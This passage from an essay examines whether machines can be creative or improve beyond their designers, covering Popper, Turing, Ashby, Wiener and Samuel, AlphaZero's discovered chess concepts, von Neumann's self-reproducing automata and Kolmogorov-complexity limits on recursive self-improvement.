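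By a routine, which she opposes to creativity, Kronfeldner means a known method for making the kind of thing in question, so a program isn't ruled out just because it follows instructions at every step. It can carry out those instructions exactly without having a method for solving the problem in front of it, much as Kekulé's brain could obey the laws of chemistry without containing a recipe for the structure of benzene.

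### What Popper proved about prediction

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper also tried to make room for creativity by showing that the future is unpredictable. According to *Popper on Determinism* (2010), he saw his criticism of determinism as crucial to defending human freedom, creativity and the rationality of science.

In a two-part 1950 paper, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", Karl Popper argued that no predicting machine can foresee all its own results, even in a world that obeys Newton's laws. To predict everything it will print tomorrow, a machine would need a complete description of its own present state, but taking in the description would change that state and make the description out of date. The machine would also have to predict its own calculation. Unless it found a shortcut, it would have to go through the same steps that lead to tomorrow's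 results, and it would finish no sooner than the results appeared. An identical machine working alongside it would do no better, because it would run at the same speed.

A predictor wired to a lamp shows the same thing. The predictor announces whether the lamp will be lit or dark at noon, and the wiring makes the lamp do the opposite. Any announcement will be wrong, although every part of the apparatus is deterministic. A second machine outside the apparatus could predict the lamp correctly, as long as its prediction didn't affect the lamp. But the predictor cannot correctly announce what a system will do if the system reacts to the announcement in this way.

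The impossibility of self-prediction does not make determinism contradict itself, because the lamp's state at noon and the predictor's mistake are both fixed. Izolda Takács, who traces the argument to Popper's 1950 paper and to Gödel's theorem, concludes that it does. According to Maynard Smith's review, Popper himself did not think anyone could refute determinism as a philosophical doctrine, and wanted to show only that science gives us no reason to accept it. He also pointed out that Laplace would have to say how precisely one must know the present to predict the future to a given accuracy, a question that has no general answer for chaotic systems.

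Popper's other argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. The claim about predicting knowledge is plausible because anyone who could predict the full content of next century's physics would already know it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* notes that Popper did not regard his brief argument for this claim as a logical proof. For a proof he pointed to his work on predictors, which covers "a human scientist or a calculating machine".

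The argument resembles Bergson's answer about the great play of tomorrow, which Hausman (1999), in *Bergson, Peirce, and Reflective Intuition*, calls ingenious. The argument does not rule out some kinds of prediction. For example, a person can reasonably predict that engineers will build better batteries within ten years without knowing how those batteries will work.

Even if its program and starting data have fixed every future improvement, a self-improving machine likewise cannot write them out in full beforehand, because it would then already have them. So Popper's arguments show that an idea can be fixed before anyone, including the machine, has had it, but not that the machine's results are undetermined. An idea fixed in this way can still be new to history when it first appears, like a digit of π that no one had calculated before.

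### A closed machine must eventually repeat itself

Determinism does set one strict limit on a machine that is finite and closed (it receives nothing from outside once it has started). If the machine has n bits of state, it can be in at most 2^n different states, so within 2^n steps it must return to a state it has already been in. Because the same state always leads to the same next state, it then repeats the same loop forever.

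On Conway's endless grid, the R-pentomino never has to repeat exactly, because its gliders keep moving outwards. On a board of 20 by 15 cells with opposite edges joined, a glider leaving on the right comes back on the left. Each of the 300 cells is either live or dead, so the board must repeat within 2^300 steps, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that took a billion billion steps a second would need about 6 × 10^64 years to go through them all. Most systems repeat much sooner. If one chose the successor of each state at random and kept those choices fixed, a 300-bit system would repeat after about 2 × 10^45 steps on average. That would still take the same computer about 6 × 10^19 years, billions of times the age of the universe.

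A closed, deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory can therefore go through only a finite number of versions of itself, and one of those is the best it will ever reach. But we can't tell from this limit how good that version is. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible states has about 40 billion digits, so something else will stop the program long before it runs out of states. The program can also escape the limit if it keeps adding memory. A program that counts upwards never repeats as long as it has room for more digits, and Turing's machines have an endless tape for this reason.

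However, a process can avoid repetition without creating anything. A 300-bit counter only adds one at each step, yet it passes through all of its about 2 × 10^90 states before it starts again.

### Would chance make the difference?

Input from outside can break the loop, and random numbers are one kind of input. (Whether they add any real power is a separate, mathematical question.) But the argument from determinism is about what deserves credit for a result, and chance is little help there. Suppose a chess program picks its next move by the decay of a radioactive atom. Nothing earlier determined the move, so the objection to determined moves doesn't apply, but the program did not think of it in any better sense than it thinks of a determined move.

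Kronfeldner poses a dilemma for people who equate creativity with freedom from causal determination. If nobody has that freedom, nobody is creative. If people do have it, presumably everyone does, and an ordinary vote would count as a creative act. Popper also came to write that indeterminism is not enough.

Peirce and Hausman would reply that they did not mean coin tosses. Peirce described a spontaneity that is "to some degree regular", and he gave *agape*, the kind of love a parent has for a child, a part in evolution. Hausman built on this idea to explain creativity, arguing that a creator cares about the unfinished work and lets it grow on its own terms. This seems quite a good description of writing a novel. But the novelist's skill, character and care for the book all exist before the next sentence does, so they are among its causes. If these causes and the laws of nature do not settle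 the sentence, whatever remains looks like chance, and it is hard to say what else it could be.

The argument applies to people as much as to machines, because none of its steps depends on a difference between them. If the state of the world in 1500 fixed every later event, it fixed the writing of *Hamlet*. If a little randomness in Shakespeare's brain was enough to make the play a creation, an engineer can give a computer the same advantage by attaching a device that turns electrical noise into random numbers.

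To make an exception for people, one has to put part of human thought outside physical causation, as Popper and the neurobiologist John Eccles did. As Maynard Smith understood them, they held that concepts and feelings can make neurons fire independently of the brain events that embody them. He admitted that he could not refute this, but objected that if the interesting activities of brains have no material causes, nobody can ever find out how brains work. Popper and Eccles may still be right, but then people differ from machines because they have immaterial minds, not because machines are deterministic. Anyone who thinks that Shakespeare would have created *Hamlet* even in a deterministic world needs a reason other than determinism to deny that a machine can create.

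## Can a machine do more than its designer put into it?

Lovelace's complaint about the Analytical Engine concerns designers, so it does not rely on determinism. She thought the engine could do nothing until people supplied the method. If that holds for every machine, a self-improving program starts with no more ability than its designers could give it, and its later versions may inherit the limit. Turing and Ashby argued against this view in the 1950s. So did Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Programs that play board games have since tested the view fairly directly.

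### Turing's replies to Lovelace

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) gave several answers to Lovelace, some much better than others. The mildest is that she was describing one machine. Turing quoted and agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had pointed out in 1949 that her remark did not rule out electronic equipment that could learn. Lovelace had seen no evidence that a machine could originate anything, but that did not show that none could.

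A stronger version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. Critics therefore need to explain why a physicist deserves credit for a discovery that grew out of her education if a program doesn't deserve credit for one that grew out of its programming. Turing's question doesn't show that any machine has been original.

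Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in predicting what they would do. He might assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result. He expected critics to say that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. That is true, but it means we can infer very little about the cause from the surprise, since even a faulty thermostat can surprise its owner.

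Turing's best reply was that people tend to assume a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once, and so they see no value in merely working them out. The rules of chess fit on a page or two and determine whether White can force a win, but learning them does not tell anyone the answer. Similarly, a designer can write a program without knowing everything it will do. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its response to a number they had not tried.

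Turing also compared ideas with neutrons entering an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from each neutron dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical. The arithmetic is the same as for a program whose gains shrink by a constant factor each round. If each idea leads on average to 0.8 others, the expected total is five ideas, including the first, and at 0.95 it is twenty. Once the average reaches one, the expected total has no limit. Turing had no evidence about what the average would be for a machine, and he described the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

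Turing also proposed building a learning machine by writing a simple program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would often know very little about what happened inside the pupil, which Turing thought made Lovelace's view look strange. He admitted that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because its rules should already determine how it will respond whatever happens to it. He answered that only rules of a "less pretentious kind" change. The chess-playing agent described earlier, with its two layers of rules, works this way.

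### Surprise and the Lovelace Test

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, points out that Lovelace's notes never mention surprise. Many artists have used new methods without surprising anybody, and a performer can astonish an audience by following somebody else's instructions exactly. Parents can't predict what a toddler will do next, but they don't usually call the toddler original for that reason. In a 1951 radio broadcast, Turing asked for slightly more than surprise. He was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if it did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated. Delacroix objects that he concentrated on anticipation and said little about what makes a result interesting.

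She separates trivial surprises, which come from our limited ability to store and process data, from those that make us question our understanding of ourselves or the world. Turing's surprises about voltages were trivial in this sense. She also separates two kinds of autonomy. A pupil who has mastered long division and a computer that can play chess both have operational autonomy. Creative autonomy requires the ability to question and change the rules or conventions one has received. She thinks a person has originated something only if the work has a future, for example because it starts a new artistic practice.

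Delacroix is right that surprise is not the same as origination, so Turing's reply about surprise does not answer Lovelace. Delacroix's own conditions are harder to apply. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that astonished Lee and the commentators. Go players have studied the move ever since, so it certainly had a future. AlphaGo could not question the rules of Go or the aim of winning, so it lacked creative autonomy in the fullest sense. But human players also accept the rules and the aim, and we still credit them with original ideas about the game.

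In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's standard into an exact test. They thought that Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, encourages programmers to use tricks. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces something and neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, so a hardware fault doesn't count.

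Whether a program passes depends on what counts as explaining its output. If designers may record every step and take as long as they like, they can trace any output back to the program's code and data, so no program will pass. If they must give an explanation that a person could follow, large neural networks routinely pass, because nobody can explain that way why a network produced one sentence rather than another. But then a program can pass because it is obscure, and it will fail once its designers understand it better, even if it produces the same output. We don't judge people this way. Poe published a step-by-step explanation of how he wrote "The Raven", and nobody has to think the poem less original because of it.

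According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that the original Lovelace Test has no clear or measurable parameters. In his replacement, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator sets constraints for a creative task, and nobody has to judge whether the result is surprising. This version is easier to carry out, but it no longer tests the relation between a machine and its designer, which was Lovelace's subject.

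### Ashby's chess player

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) asked whether a chess machine could develop better judgement than its designer could supply. This was a more useful question because experiments could eventually answer it. A machine that won only by looking more moves ahead than its designer would not settle it.

Ashby thought a machine could do more than its designer put into it, given random variation and feedback from results. A random source generates ways of playing a game, including some that the designer would never have considered. The machine tries them, keeps those that win and drops the rest. The designer has to know what counts as winning, but that takes much less skill than knowing how to win. In a 1946 letter, Turing had already told Ashby that a general-purpose computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject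 them" (quoted in Greif, 2018, *The Action of the Brain*).

The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's reprinted papers, connects the chess question with the argument from design for God's existence. A machine that can use information from its own experience can come to show more design than its builder put in. Its true designer is the builder together with the environment. Descartes could have accepted this, because the total cause may still contain everything in the effect. But this conclusion undermines Paley's reasoning, since the environment's contribution need not come from a mind. For an animal species, much of that contribution comes from weather, food and predators.

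Ashby presented his idea in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of American meetings on cybernetics. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener and von Neumann, objected that noise adds no information and that a systematic search would do just as well.

Bigelow was right about noise. Random numbers carry no information about chess, and a machine that tested the same candidates in a fixed order would find the same winners. A 1956 theorem about machines with a random source also supports this view. So does Ashby's own demonstration machine, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. When the needles were not stable at their central positions, the machine changed its internal settings until they were. Ashby had taken its roughly 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers. Since a table is a fixed list, the Homeostat was making a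 systematic search in a jumbled order.

Turing's 1950 paper gives the practical case for randomness. Suppose we want a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. We can work upwards from 51 or pick numbers at random. Random picking needs no record of what we have tried, and it avoids the danger of starting in a long stretch with no solutions. In this example, though, working upwards finds the only solution, 81, in 31 tries, while random picks from the 149 candidates would take 149 tries on average. Turing thought random search would suit learning because many different kinds of behaviour would satisfy a teacher. That may be so, but searching a shuffled list would have the same advantage.

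Ashby was right about feedback, which matters more than noise. A systematic search needs the results of games as much as a random one does, and the designer doesn't know those results in advance. Either kind of search can use them to develop judgement that the designer lacks. Bigelow's objection therefore shows that Ashby's machine could do without noise, but not that the machine is limited to its designer's ability.

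### The intelligence amplifier

Four years later, in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) extended the argument to problems too hard for any human being. He began by claiming that ideas are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, there are about 2^73 possible strings of that length. If each left or right turn of a colliding air molecule counts as a binary digit, then by his calculation the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles the equation isn't yet a mathematician, because the same child will just as readily doodle a false one. Ashby concluded that we should admire a genius for the ability to select.

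A designer can use a small act of selection to start a process that does most of the selecting. A critic will object that a selecting device can select only what its designer made it to select. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who says that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet one stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his effort only moves the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal turns the wheels. Energy is conserved at both stages, but the second involves far more of it.

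Ashby's example was a man who needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit, meaning one choice between two equal possibilities. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The example slightly overstates the power of the process, because the secretary needs a name that distinguishes Green from the other 49,999 subscribers, so the man must tell her more than one bit. He can do so easily because he has already narrowed the field to two. The directory supplies the number, as the coal supplied the power, so he doesn't need to know it.

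For a harder problem, the designer states the conditions an answer must meet. Ashby imagined asking a machine for an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed people, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. The machine keeps making changes as long as any condition fails. He proved that if the whole system comes to rest, the conditions must hold, because otherwise the machine would still be changing something. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will come to rest, or that people will like the resulting economy.

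It also doesn't show how long the search will take. Suppose an answer has 1,000 components, with 100 options for each. If the machine can test only complete answers, there are 100^1000, or 10^2000, combinations to try. At one a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^1992 years. At a million million a second, it would still take about 3 × 10^1980 years. If the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most 100 trials for each, or 100,000 in total, which would take a little over a day at one a second.

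Searching for a solution is much faster when there is feedback on partial success. A padlock that opens only when every dial is right doesn't show whether any single dial is right, but a worn lock that clicks whenever one dial is right can be opened in a few minutes. Ashby thought that many real problems lie between these extremes, because economies and other large systems often have parts that work fairly independently. He also noted that small changes often have small effects, so a searcher can tell when it is getting closer to a solution. He considered chess unusually difficult because moving a rook by one square can change the whole position.

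The search would be much shorter still if every test could rule out half of the remaining answers. The machine would then need only about 6,644 yes-or-no tests (log₂ 100^1000). It cannot reliably find the answer with fewer, because picking one answer out of 100^1000 takes that much information.

Ashby placed a limit on his own proposal in *What is an intelligent machine?*, where he wrote that people and machines alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. Turing had noticed the same limit in teaching. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, he wrote, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it.

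### Wiener against Samuel

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played checkers and improved with practice. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used it to argue against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. He reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. He thought it showed originality in its tactics, and even in how it weighted the different parts of its strategy.

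Wiener saw this as a danger. He accepted that people might in principle eventually understand everything a machine does, but a fast machine could finish its task long before they understood it. He gave the example of a bottle factory whose machinery is set to produce as much as possible. The owner could go bankrupt with a vast stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

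Samuel replied in the same journal four months later. In the main passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

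Samuel and Wiener were partly talking about different things. Samuel was right that the aim of winning at checkers came from him. But by allowing the machine "subsidiary" intentions, he conceded most of what Wiener needed for his argument. A plan to sacrifice a piece now for a better position later comes from the aim of winning, and a machine may derive plans that its programmer could never have found. The bottle factory also shows that a machine can do harm even when its aims come from people. The machinery follows its instructions exactly and still ruins the owner, because the instructions omitted what the owner really wanted. Samuel's last argument works only if human thought is not mechanical, which he assumed but did not show.

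Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. Yet Samuel also expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do. By then, the two disagreed mostly about how dangerous machines were and very little about what machines could do.

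### What the game programs learned

Samuel's program is only a partial answer to Ashby's question. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of board features. Samuel gave it 38 features, of which it used 16 at a time. It adjusted the weights by comparing its score for a position with the score it got after looking further ahead, and it replaced weak features with others from Samuel's list. It learned to play better than Samuel by combining his ideas better than he could. But however long it practised, it could never use a feature that was missing from his list, and in 1959 he wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory way for a program to invent its own features.

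Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is weaker evidence because it used human chess knowledge and its strength came mainly from speed, which Ashby had deliberately set aside.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a much better test. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, a neural network and a training method, but no human games and no advice about strategy. It began by playing itself almost at random. The network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search explored the suggestions. Training then brought the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. AlphaZero played about 44 million training games, using random numbers to vary them, so it followed Ashby's recipe quite closely.

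It also avoided his impossible search. Nobody could try every combination of a network's millions of adjustable numbers, so the training method calculates, for each number, whether a small increase would make the errors larger or smaller. The numbers are not independent, but each gets its own feedback, like the dials on the worn padlock.

AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people already knew about chess. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts from the network, though it was trained without human games. To outplay the best human judgement, AlphaZero would also need ideas that people didn't already have.

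Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that might be new to human players. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a simple pattern of activity inside the network that was stronger along the preferred line. Each pattern was a candidate concept. To check that a candidate was useful, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Finally, they kept only candidates that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games.

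They then worked with four of the world's best players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

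| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, let a black pawn chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

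The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is suggestive but weak. Only four took part, and no comparison group studied equally strange positions unrelated to the concepts. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the players may simply have learned to look for odder moves. The novelty of the concepts is also hard to judge. Provoking a pawn to advance and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, so what is new is probably how AlphaZero combined them and when it used them.

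A different chess network gives some further evidence. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers. The deeper layers might use ideas people don't have, or they might hold familiar ideas in a form that is harder to read.

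Before the teaching experiment began, some of the best players alive missed AlphaZero's move in three quarters of the first set of puzzles. This result matters more to Ashby's question than the experiment itself does. The researchers had picked positions likely to be difficult, but AlphaZero is also far stronger than any human player. Its designers could not have given it judgement that world champions lacked, so a machine can develop better judgement than its designer can give it.

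AlphaZero doesn't break Ashby's rule that good selection requires information from outside, even though it produced all 44 million results itself. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, which already determine the best moves, and AlphaZero had to work out some of their consequences. Turing said people undervalue this kind of work. In principle, anyone with the original program, the rules and the same random numbers could run the training again and get the same network. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, then, almost nothing came out of AlphaZero that had not been put in, and Samuel was right. But its designers still had to run the program to find out about the bishop move.

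## Can a mechanism produce something more complex than itself?

If almost nothing came out of AlphaZero that its designers had not put in, a program that writes its own successor may seem unable to write anything more complex than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design some of the first electronic computers, presented a similar puzzle at a symposium in Pasadena in September 1948. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he reasoned that if machine A can build machine B, A must somehow contain a complete description of B, along with the machinery that reads the description and carries it out. So A has everything that B has and more, and each generation of machines ought to be simpler than the last.

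The claim that a mechanism cannot produce something more complex than itself is close to Descartes's principle about causes, applied to machines. Living things seem to refute it. Animals have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complex.

### A builder, a copier and a tape

Von Neumann imagined a reservoir full of floating parts, of about a dozen kinds, and a machine that picks them up and joins them together. Could such a machine make another exactly like itself? His design combines three smaller machines with an instruction, which is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape:

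- The constructor, A, reads a tape that describes any machine and builds that machine.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape, whatever it describes.
- The controller, C, makes A build the machine on the tape, makes B copy the tape, puts the copy into the new machine and sets it loose.

If the tape describes A, B and C together, A builds a second set of all three, B copies the tape, and C puts the copy inside the new set. The offspring has everything its parent had, so it can reproduce in turn.

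The puzzle came from assuming that the tape has to describe everything in the offspring, including the offspring's tape. Such a tape would contain a description of itself, which would contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's tape describes only A, B and C, and B can copy the tape without a description of it. Rocha (2025) explains in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that the machine uses its tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as a string of symbols to copy. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, though nobody knew the structure of DNA until five years after the lecture.

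The trick also works in English, as in this instruction: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:" Anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction again. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, and most quines work like this.

Copying without loss does not increase complexity. The constructor can build machines larger than itself, but von Neumann did not find this surprising, because a larger machine needs a longer tape, which something has to supply. To explain how complexity could increase, he considered accidental changes to the tape. Suppose the tape also describes an extra device, F, which plays no part in reproduction. A change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of F leaves them fertile, and they and their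 descendants make a slightly different device, F′. Damage to the parent's body is not passed on, because the offspring inherit only the tape. Variation and selection can then build up useful changes to the tape over many generations.

Von Neumann concluded that below some minimum level, complication is "probably degenerative", so machines can make only simpler machines. Above that level, they can reproduce themselves or even build "higher entities". In later lectures, quoted at length in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he said that above a critical size the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others of greater potential than itself.

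The construction proves that offspring need not be simpler than their parents, and von Neumann later worked it out in detail on a grid of cells with 29 possible states each. The threshold is much vaguer, because he never defined "complication" exactly. He came closest when he called it "the potentiality to do things". He did not think the ability to self-copy was enough to put something above the threshold. According to Rocha, he considered self-copying trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for what a machine needs to pass on variations. That ability allows a line of machines to improve, but improvement also depends on accidents to the tape and on a world in which some variants do better than others. Von Neumann's model therefore explains how complexity can grow, but does not show that a closed system could make it grow.

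### From self-copying to self-simulation

A program can be copied with one command, so the ability to reproduce probably doesn't separate programs that keep improving from those that get stuck. Zhang and colleagues propose that a program's ability to simulate itself does, and they call the dividing line the introspection threshold.

They start from a theorem that the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Take any computable method f that turns one program into another. Kleene proved that there is always some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. In practice, this means that a programmer can write any program as though it already had its own complete text to work with, because a version of the quine trick will supply the text. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that repeats four steps:

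1. It reconstructs its own text from a description stored inside it.
2. It simulates itself for at most T steps.
3. It scores the result.
4. It changes the text in the light of the score, and the changed program takes over.

They prove that such a program can reach any program text in a finite number of changes, and that it can rewrite the parts of itself that do the scoring and changing. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because in the proof the scoring step accepts everything and the program works through all possible strings in order until it reaches the target. A machine that printed every possible book in order would reach *Hamlet* in the same way, but it would have no way to identify it.

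They also prove something like the converse. Suppose that a finite program gets no outside help with its own text, and can work out and carry out any edit to any part of itself. Then it must contain a description of itself and some machinery for reading the description.

The conjecture goes further. In its formal version, only a system with this architecture can sustain recursive self-modification. In its looser version, errors accumulate and progress stalls below a critical level of self-modelling, while each round brings a real gain at or above that level. Zhang and colleagues prove neither version. Their converse theorem is limited because it concerns the power to make every possible edit, which a program may not need in order to improve. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess without simulating its own training program. The theorem's condition about outside help is also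 very strict. The theorem no longer applies if an ordinary program opens the file that holds its own text, because the operating system has then supplied the text.

Zhang and colleagues also put blind mutation on the degenerative side of the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with von Neumann's account, in which accidental changes to the tape allow self-reproducing machines to become more complicated. Their assessment of current language models is more plausible. They find no evidence that a model has complete access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights take up far more space than the text a model can read at one time. But that matters for self-improvement only if the conjecture, or something like it, is true.

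### How complex can the nth version be?

Kolmogorov complexity turns the vague question of whether complexity can grow into one with an exact answer, at least for a closed, deterministic system. Suppose that a program P₀ receives no data and no random numbers, and prints the complete text of its successor, P₁. Then P₁ prints P₂, and so on. (Any notes that one version leaves for the next count as part of the next version's text.)

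To recover the nth version, a computer needs only three things: the shortest program for P₀, the number n, and a fixed set of instructions to run each version in turn and stop at the nth. The fixed instructions take some constant number of bits, c. Written in binary, n takes about log₂ n bits. The computer also has to know where the number ends and the rest of the program begins, and one standard way of marking this adds about 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. So, for n of 2 or more,

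K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

For a million rounds of rewriting, the two logarithmic terms are 19.9 and 8.6 bits. Apart from the constant, those rounds can therefore add less than 29 bits, which is not enough for four characters of ordinary text. A billion billion rounds can add at most about 72 bits, again apart from the constant.

Even these few bits need not be anything the program has learned. The handbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) gives the example of a string of n ones, which a program of about log n bits can print. A program that only added a 1 to the end of its own text each round would gain complexity about as fast as the bound allows, without ever getting better at anything.

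### Does more complexity mean more ability?

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, used this kind of reasoning against recursive self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about superhuman AI, one of his objections was that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (another name for Kolmogorov complexity). Strictly speaking, the output can be more complex by a few bits. Mahoney later proved that the complexity of a self-improving program's nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and Yampolskiy took this to imply that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

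Mahoney defined self-improvement narrowly. In a message that another subscriber, Denis (2008), quoted in *Re: A model of RSI*, Mahoney wrote that it must not use any outside information that was unavailable at the start, so he excluded evolution, human education and machine learning. The bound does not cover an AI system that learns from laboratory measurements or from its users, because such a system is not closed. Some very useful outside help, however, adds hardly any complexity. A proof checker is a fairly short program, so consulting one a billion times can increase a system's complexity by at most about the length of the checker, plus the few bits needed to specify the number of rounds.

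Mahoney's list also included the objection that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy gives a similar argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself so that it can. The original program did the rewriting, so it could solve the problem after all.

This argument uses "can" in two senses. The successor can solve the problem within an hour, while the original program could solve it eventually, by producing the successor, but perhaps not within an hour. Similarly, an engineer who spends a year building a machine that does a job in a minute could not have done the job that quickly before building it.

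The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the bound on complexity but denied that it limits ability. His main example, in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), is a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth, and then prints the winner. By Kolmogorov's measure, the winner is hardly more complex than the program, since running the program is enough to produce it. The winner might still be as capable as anything evolution has produced. A few million random changes would make it far more complex but very probably ruin it.

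Yudkowsky traced the mistake to a theorem about the halting problem. A program that correctly decides whether each program of up to N bits halts must have a complexity of nearly N bits. People then infer that a program can solve more problems by becoming more complex. This does not follow, because the theorem gives only the minimum complexity of such a solver, and most programs of that complexity would get nowhere near solving the problem. Yudkowsky noted that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would also increase a program's complexity.

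He thought that a closed system with unlimited memory need not miss any mathematics either, because it could simulate every experience it might have had in the outside world, together with its own reaction to each. This seems right for mathematics, though the computing time would be absurd, but it doesn't work for facts about our particular world. A closed program could list every possible telephone directory, but it could not tell which one was in use. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he remarked that looking at the real stars is good for finding out where in the universe you are. The bound seriously limits knowledge of that kind, so a machine that needs it has to observe the world.

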